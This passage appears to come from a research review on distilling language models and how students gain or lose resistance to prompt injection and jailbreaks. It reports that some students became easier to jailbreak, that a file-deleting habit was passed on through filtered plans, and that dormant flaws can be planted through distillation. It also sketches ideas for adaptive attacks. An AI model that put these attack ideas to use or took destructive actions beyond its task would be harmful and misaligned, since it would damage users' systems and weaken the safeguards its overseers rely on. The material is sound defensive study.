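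A second measurement shows that students can match a teacher's answers in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, training on answers and training on activations worked equally well against sycophancy, but training on answers moved the student's activations further from those the clean question would have produced. The student learned to give the clean answer without learning to process the question as though it were clean. Christiano and colleagues expected the student to discard the teacher's method in the same way. An attack can then succeed by exploiting whatever method the student learned instead, which can't be identified from the recorded answers.

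### A teacher that rewrites the question

Another kind of teacher removes misleading text before answering. System 2 Attention, a method from Meta, calls a language model twice. *System 2 Attention (S2A)*, a summary of the research, explains that the first call rewrites the input without its irrelevant or misleading parts, and the second answers from the rewritten version. If a user writes, "What is the capital of Australia? I'm fairly sure it's Sydney," the first call might reduce this to "What is the capital of Australia?" The second call then answers without seeing the user's guess.

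System 2 Attention is a small decomposed system, since its second call never reads the original text. But the first call reads all of it and returns free text, so it could pass a hidden instruction to the second, as the agents in Paul and Nandy's team did. The method may help with a user's honest mistake but offer little protection against an attacker who knows how it works.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give the answers of such slow methods directly. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The researchers run the slow method on many examples, keep those on which its answers are consistent enough, and train the model to produce the final answers from the original inputs. With System 2 Attention, the student therefore reads the misleading opinion that its teacher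 had removed.

Researchers tried distilling four slow methods on five tasks. Distillation worked for questions that contained biased opinions or irrelevant information, and on some tasks the student did better than its teacher. According to the technology news site The Decoder, students trained on System 2 Attention performed about as well as the slow method. The researchers could not distill chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out the steps of a calculation or argument before it answers.

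One possible explanation is that "ignore what the user thinks the answer is" is a simple rule that a model can apply while reading, whereas a long calculation has intermediate results that a model may need to write down. If so, the student's security depends on how the teacher stays safe. The email assistant follows a simple rule, which is to ignore everything in the email except the date. Christiano's system would judge a persuasive argument by checking many separate inferences. That looks more like a long calculation, so a student that has to answer at once may lose the protection it provides.

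The results concern ordinary accuracy, because the biased opinions did not come from an attacker trying to defeat the student. The filter also creates a security problem, because it discards a hostile email if the teacher's answers to it differ across several runs. The student then gets the fewest examples of the inputs on which the teacher is least reliable, and an attacker is likely to look for those inputs.

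### A teacher made of debating agents

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distil a debate among several agents into one model because a debate takes many model calls and one agent's error can spread to the others. They ask whether a single model can learn to reason as well as the group without its "collaborative vulnerabilities".

In most of the experiments, five copies of a model work on a question for up to three rounds. Each copy first answers alone, then reads what the others wrote in later rounds and may revise its answer. The researchers keep the reasoning of the copies whose final answers are right, giving priority to cases in which a copy corrected a mistake after criticism. The student model learns from these records in one of three ways. It may imitate the reasoning and the answer, learn from several different solutions to the same question, or produce its own reasoning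 while another model scores each step. On average, training raised accuracy by 4.8%, and the students did only slightly worse than the full debate.

The paper also reports better robustness, but in a different sense. Its robustness tests include no adversary, so they don't show whether the student is harder to attack than the debate or the original model. The main test uses questions from TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common human falsehoods. It scores answers by how many words and phrases they share with reference answers, and the best student's score on one such measure rose from 0.60 to 0.66. This overlap measures truthfulness only loosely, since adding the word "not" can make a true answer false while barely changing the score. Other tests measure how well students trained on mathematics answer questions about documents and summarise meetings. One student's score on meeting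 summaries rose from 14.9 to 17.8 out of 100.

The debate wouldn't be a secure teacher in any case, because every copy reads the whole question and the others' free text. Christiano's argument depends on limiting both. The experiments by Nöther and colleagues show how often one compromised agent can persuade the rest.

The way Luo and colleagues select their records might even create a weakness. It favours examples in which a copy changes its mind after criticism, and keeps only records that end with the right answer. This removes cases in which bad criticism talked a copy out of a correct answer, unless the copy later recovered. A student trained on these records could learn that giving way to criticism is usually right. An attacker could then put a confident but false objection in an email to try to make the model abandon a correct answer. The experiments don't test for this, but a company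 that distils from debates would have good reason to.

Their results also bear on Christiano's worry that a student may be too small to represent secure behaviour. When the number of debating copies rose from 5 to 10 and 20, a student with eight billion parameters improved a little, but one with 0.6 billion did not benefit and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller student's limited capacity. A more elaborate teacher can therefore be worse for a small student, and some rounds of amplification might make the teacher more secure without doing the same for its student.

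### A teacher with a written policy, and time to think

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, the teacher is a model that receives a request along with the relevant rules from a written safety policy. It reasons about how the rules apply, then answers. The developers remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules on its own. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the policy.

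This student no longer has the policy in its prompt, but it still writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it keeps more of its teacher's process than the email student does. The method therefore shows that training can move a policy from the prompt into the model's parameters, but not what would happen if the student also had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, which is closer to what Christiano's plan requires.

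Researchers have estimated what the reasoning contributes by varying how long a model reasons before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning often lowered the success rate of attacks on the company's reasoning models, though not for some kinds of attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) challenges the assumption that attackers have no access to the reasoning, and finds that longer reasoning makes models less robust when attackers do have access. Christiano acknowledged a similar problem with meta-execution, where a longer computation gives a harmful phrase more chances to appear.

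A student that answers without reasoning first may therefore miss some attacks that the teacher would have noticed, but it also has no reasoning for an attacker to exploit. The Gemini results suggest that training can provide some of the missing protection, since the trained model resisted 97% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks with its reasoning mode off. That figure comes from a fixed set of jailbreaks, though, and reasoning may help most against attacks that nobody anticipated during training.

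### Attacks designed for the trained model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives a strong reason to be cautious about all of these low rates. It tested a range of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that work by training the model, using attacks designed for each defence. The original papers reported that attacks rarely succeeded against most of these defences, but most of the defences failed against the new attacks.

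None of the experiments described so far has passed a test of this kind. Dhouib and colleagues tried one using PISmith, a program that learns to write better injections by trial and error. It rewards attacks that succeed and produces more like them. For most combinations of model and defence, no attack earned a reward, so the program had nothing to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leave the question open.

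Their caution is justified, since defensive distillation also looked secure until Carlini and Wagner restored the signal the attack needed. Training an attacker against gradually stronger opponents worked against KataGo and might supply that signal here. A company that trains an email student could save copies of it throughout its training. The attacking program could start with the untrained model, on which injections often succeed, and move to a later copy whenever its success rate became high enough. An outside attacker wouldn't have those copies but could practise on other models with weaker defences.

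A direct test would also need a secure decomposed teacher, which none of the experiments in this section has. RAISED and consistency training protect the teacher by showing it a clean input. The rewriting and debating teachers pass free text between their parts. To compare a secured email assistant with its student, researchers would have to give attackers the same time, number of attempts and feedback against each. Steering to the wrong date should count as a successful attack against either.

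### Distilling the parts separately

Distillation can make a system more secure. In *Jatmo*, Piet and colleagues defend against prompt injection with models that each do a single task. They start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and leave out the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. Instead, they have an ordinary chatbot answer many examples of one task, such as summarising a document, and train the base model to reproduce the answers. Prompt injection works much less well on the resulting model than on the chatbot, because the model has not learned to follow instructions in general.

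This student is safer because it can do less. It also suggests distilling the email assistant in parts, as a company could do with a CaMeL system. One small model, h′, would learn to imitate the reading model, and another, g′, would learn to imitate the rest of the assistant. For a request r and an email e, the output would be

T′(r, e) = g′(r, h′(e)).

Ordinary code would still check that h′ has returned a date or "none". Both students may make mistakes that their teachers didn't, and an attacker may find h′ easier to fool than h. But whatever either student has learned, the code limits the email's influence to a choice among 366 answers.

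Keeping the boundary slows the distilled system very little. Suppose that the original system uses 2,000 calls to read an email carefully and 500 to plan what to do. Distilling the two parts separately reduces these 2,500 calls to two. Distilling everything into a one-pass model saves only one more call and loses the guarantee. A system with many parts needs more extra calls, but a company can choose which boundaries to keep. The boundaries worth keeping are those that separate untrusted text from an important action and need to let through only a little information. The company can merge all 2,000 calls inside the reading part, because a mistake there can only produce a wrong date.

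As with the original assistant, the protection is weak if the reader has to write a summary, or if the attacker only wants a false answer, such as a better grade for a job application. A reader that can't follow general instructions should still help in both cases, because the attacker needs a method that doesn't rely on the reader obeying an order. Measuring how much it helps requires adaptive testing.

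Separate distillation fits Christiano's wider plan less well. A company that sells a calendar assistant knows in advance which parts it needs, but iterated amplification needs an agent that can answer any subquestion that comes up in the next round, which a reader trained only to find dates can't do. A general reader would have to accept a question along with the text and follow instructions in the question while ignoring any in the text. *Jatmo* leaves out this ability, and developers would again have to rely on training to keep the two kinds of instruction apart.

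## Safety lost or flaws passed on when language models are distilled

RAISED deliberately trains a student to resist attacks. Developers more often distil a model to make it cheaper or better at some task, and train the student only on the teacher's answers. In several experiments, this harmed the student's security as a side effect.

### Students that learned refusals and became less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. They gave it 28,190 prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on its answers, without the reasoning. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge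 the answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for each student.

| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave unsafe answers more often after training, although repeated runs showed that Llama's increase could be chance. The rate also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so small size can't be the whole explanation. Part of Qwen's increase came from greater fluency. In Swahili and Javanese, which the training data didn't include, it gave fewer incoherent answers after training but more unsafe ones.

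Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations and test one by changing the training data. They suspected that students become less safe by learning from "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without causing harm, such as a careful reply about a controversial historical event. Another model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, and roughly halved Gemma's rate of unsafe answers compared with training on the full dataset. This supports the explanation, but the reduced dataset was also smaller and more uniform. Training on a random selection of the same size would help to separate these effects. The teacher may decide in its reasoning which sensitive questions to answer, while a student that sees only the answers may learn to answer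 such questions in general.

Another explanation is that the student magnifies the teacher's failures. If o1-mini failed as often on the training prompts as on MultiJail, about 870 of its training answers would be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cited earlier research on bias to support this idea, but did not isolate the effect in their own experiment.

They think the most important cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning. As evidence, they report that the students' scores on school mathematics problems fell by 4.6 to 7.8 points. But the scores fell by similar amounts after training on simple refusals, and that training made two of the students safer. The lower mathematics scores therefore don't show that the students forgot their safety training.

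### Harmless examples and the chat format

Training data that mentions nothing harmful can still weaken a model's refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The models learned partly from the answers and partly by matching the probabilities of a larger model from the same family.

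They also varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives a conversation. A chat template adds special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. They trained some students with these markers and others without, but tested the safety of all of them with the markers, as in ordinary use. The table gives the attack success rate on two collections of harmful requests. The last column is for models trained on the same data in the chat format without a teacher.

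| Student and test | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers | Trained with markers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
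| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

On SORRY-Bench, distillation raised Gemma's rate by 35.3 points with the markers but by only 3.1 points without them. However, training without a teacher reduced safety about as much as distillation did for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on data without refusals, whether or not that training is distillation. The teacher appears to have added to the loss mainly for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

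To see what had changed inside the students, the researchers measured a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Distillation without markers left this direction almost unchanged. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. With markers, the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to connect refusing with the chat format, and that thousands of harmless conversations in this format weaken the connection.

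Leaving out the markers also reduced what the students learned. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the markers but only to 23.6 without them.

The researchers also tested using the markers for only the teacher or only the student. Llama's HarmBench rate stayed between 11.4% and 13.4%, close to its original level. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but this fits the results poorly, because Llama's rate was high whenever the two formats matched, even when neither included the markers. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format.

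This means that training the email assistant's student on a million harmless records about lunches could weaken whatever resistance to hidden instructions its starting model had. This experiment did not include prompt injection tests, so the size of that risk is unknown.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models built from existing Qwen and Llama models. If one of them is easier to jailbreak than R1, the reason could be distillation, its smaller size, or weak refusals in the model it started from. Comparing each distilled model with its own starting model controls for size and for those weak refusals.

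*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) makes this comparison. On average, the distilled models were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content, and two scores on a test of whether models decline risky questions fell by 1.29% and 4.93%. These losses are small compared with Gemma's in the other experiments, although an average over six models can hide a large loss in one of them. Additional safety training raised the distilled models' accuracy to 83.12%, above the 76.17% of the models before distillation. Developers can apparently restore the safety lost in distillation, at least on test questions of this kind.

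R1's students also learn to write out their reasoning, which can pass on flaws too. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models still produced harmful responses after training on safe responses from R1. The researchers traced this to risky patterns in the reasoning that came with those responses. Some of the reasoning identified a possible harm but elaborated on it anyway, and some concluded that the model should refuse but was followed by a harmful answer. A developer who checks only the final answers would miss these patterns and train the student on them.

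Students distilled from R1 may also share a weakness. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), whether R1's eight-billion-parameter Llama student refuses can depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. For some prompts, two opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to opposite outcomes. The same patterns appeared in a Qwen student of R1, which comes from a different model family, so they probably came from the shared teacher. If so, an attack that influences the first sentence could work on both students.

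Distillation can also leave behind safeguards that aren't part of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that people who distil a model without permission can copy its abilities without the accompanying safety measures. The brief gives no measurements, but this is clearly true of any filter that runs outside the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

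A student model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

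The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student share a starting model. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that both start with parameters θ and that training has moved the teacher a small distance, to θ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some training input change with its parameters. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

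δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

and the part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

Δ · δ = η|JΔ|².

This is never negative, whatever the input is about. Each step therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction unless their outputs already agree. A student from another family has different parameters and a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Even when the student and teacher start with the same parameters, moving partly towards the teacher doesn't necessarily transfer every trait. The calculation also covers only a teacher whose parameters have changed, but the cat-loving teacher was only given a different prompt.

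Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank controls how complicated it can be. A model that originally named wolves 8.9% of the time did so 50.4% of the time after training at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared for the animals they tested.

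The wolf result also depended on Qwen's standard system prompt, which the researchers used in both training and testing. When they removed it for the test, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Most of the effect depended on the trained addition being active at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. This gives a company limited protection, because it will often use the same system prompt in training and in its product.

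In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model in a harmful habit, deleting files and accounts. They then had it write 400 plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, such as reading a file. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge", and trained a copy of the original Llama model on the rest.

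The test used 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which either a destructive or a harmless action was plausible. In one version the student only wrote a plan, while in another it could use tools, see the results and investigate before acting. For comparison, other students learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, or from one trained on the deletion tasks with the destructive actions replaced by reversible ones.

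| Model | First action destructive, plan only | First action destructive, using tools | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the increase in the first column is unrelated to deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students picked up that habit. When the students could investigate before acting, the two comparison students returned almost to the original rate, while the deleting teacher's student was still 20 points above them. The transfer varied greatly between training runs, with three runs giving rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the plan-only test.

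Inspecting the records more closely didn't help. A second language model checked 1,200 plans that had passed the filter and objected to one. Students trained on the rest still chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of cases. The filter may itself have carried information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the other teachers'. The missing tasks could then reveal the teacher's habits even if every remaining plan was harmless. But the habit also passed between larger models whose filters kept most of the plans, so this can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues did not identify how the habit was passed on.

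Their evidence is weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% before training, but in one of its three runs the rate fell to 3.6%. A random-task teacher had raised the Llama student's rate by 15 points on the same test, so the Qwen student's nine-point rise could come from distillation in general. All these experiments used LoRA. Given what Nief and colleagues found about number lists, repeating the test with full training would be valuable.

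The danger that a student will pick up a teacher's trait is greatest when many answers are acceptable, as in continuing a list of random numbers or planning a routine task. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait passed through the points where teacher and student would have chosen different next tokens, and hiding those points during training stopped the transfer. An email usually proposes one date, so a teacher that reads it correctly has little opportunity to pass on anything else. A student that learns to draft whole replies is much more exposed.

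Chen, Li and colleagues showed in *Taught Well Learned Ill* that a malicious supplier can also plant a flaw that stays dormant in the teacher and appears only after distillation.

### A fresh student can lose a hidden ability

Distillation can also remove dangerous abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which means training a model to lose an ability such as knowledge about weapons. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

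In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on only the English text. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student began as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other began with random parameters. Both came to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student copied from the bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

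The same difference appeared when the teacher was a bilingual model with its Korean suppressed, and when the skill to remove was multiplication and division. The teacher still had the ability in its parameters, but its outputs no longer showed it, so a student trained from scratch had little to learn it from. A student that starts as a copy of the original model already has the ability and can match the teacher by learning to suppress it.

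Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts with parameters

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ now stands for the suppressed model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α generally made the ability harder to recover but required more training. At its strongest setting, the method was about as robust as retraining without the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. On a more realistic test with a two-billion-parameter model and knowledge related to weapons, it again slowed recovery, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%.

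The attacker in these experiments can retrain the model, but someone sending an email can't. A model that relearns slowly may still fail on a cleverly worded prompt. The result is still useful for the email student because it distinguishes matching a secure teacher's behaviour from losing the ability an attack would exploit.

### The starting model, the records and the training signal

Suppose A obeys instructions hidden in emails, but the code around it prevents any harm. The assistant's records contain only safe commands. Whether the student still obeys hidden instructions depends on where it starts and whether the records include hostile emails. The table gives the most likely outcomes based on these experiments.

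| Student starts as | Only ordinary emails in the records | Hostile emails paired with safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | It probably keeps the weakness, because nothing in training corrects it | It learns to resist similar attacks, but the old behaviour may return under a different one |
| A model that never learned to follow instructions | It doesn't inherit the habit from A, but may adopt a bad rule, such as answering "none" to a footer | It can learn the safe response directly, but may still fail on unfamiliar attacks |

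Starting with random parameters looks better in both columns, but such a network can't learn English from calendar commands alone. Lee and colleagues distilled their fresh students on large amounts of general text. The base model in *Jatmo* is a compromise, since it can already process English. In iterated amplification, the choice that needs the least training is to start each student as a copy of A, which already answers the easier questions. But this also keeps A's weaknesses and creates the shared starting point that helps hidden traits pass to the student.

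The training signal can change how often a distilled model refuses requests, even when the starting model, teacher and prompts are the same. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The student wrote its own answers, and training compared them with the probabilities of a larger Qwen model, the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. The student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's when training compared the next token at each point, but the student came to refuse nearly everything when training compared complete answers.

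The second method favours openings after which teacher and student agree. If π(v) is the teacher's probability for a next token v, and D(v) measures how much their continuations differ after v, the student in effect learns from an altered teacher whose probabilities are proportional to

π(v) × e^(−D(v)).

Suppose a token that opens a refusal has a probability of 17.5% and one that opens a helpful answer has 82.5%. Refusals are short and formulaic, so D might be 1 after the refusal token and 10 after the helpful one. The altered teacher then refuses more than 99.9% of the time. D changes as the student does, but by then the student may already have learned to refuse. A student that drafts email replies could learn the same fault from a teacher that rarely refuses.

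Token-by-token comparison can measure the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities in either direction. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the teacher gives the safe one a probability of 90% while the student gives it one in 100,000. Forward KL, the version used in RAISED, pushes the student towards the safe response with a strength of about 0.9. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability, which leaves about 0.00014. Strauss and colleagues observed the resulting slowdown when they taught a student to use unfamiliar programming tools. In their refusal experiment, all the token-by-token methods worked, perhaps because the student already knew how to refuse. Reverse KL would have more difficulty teaching a safe response that the student almost never gives.
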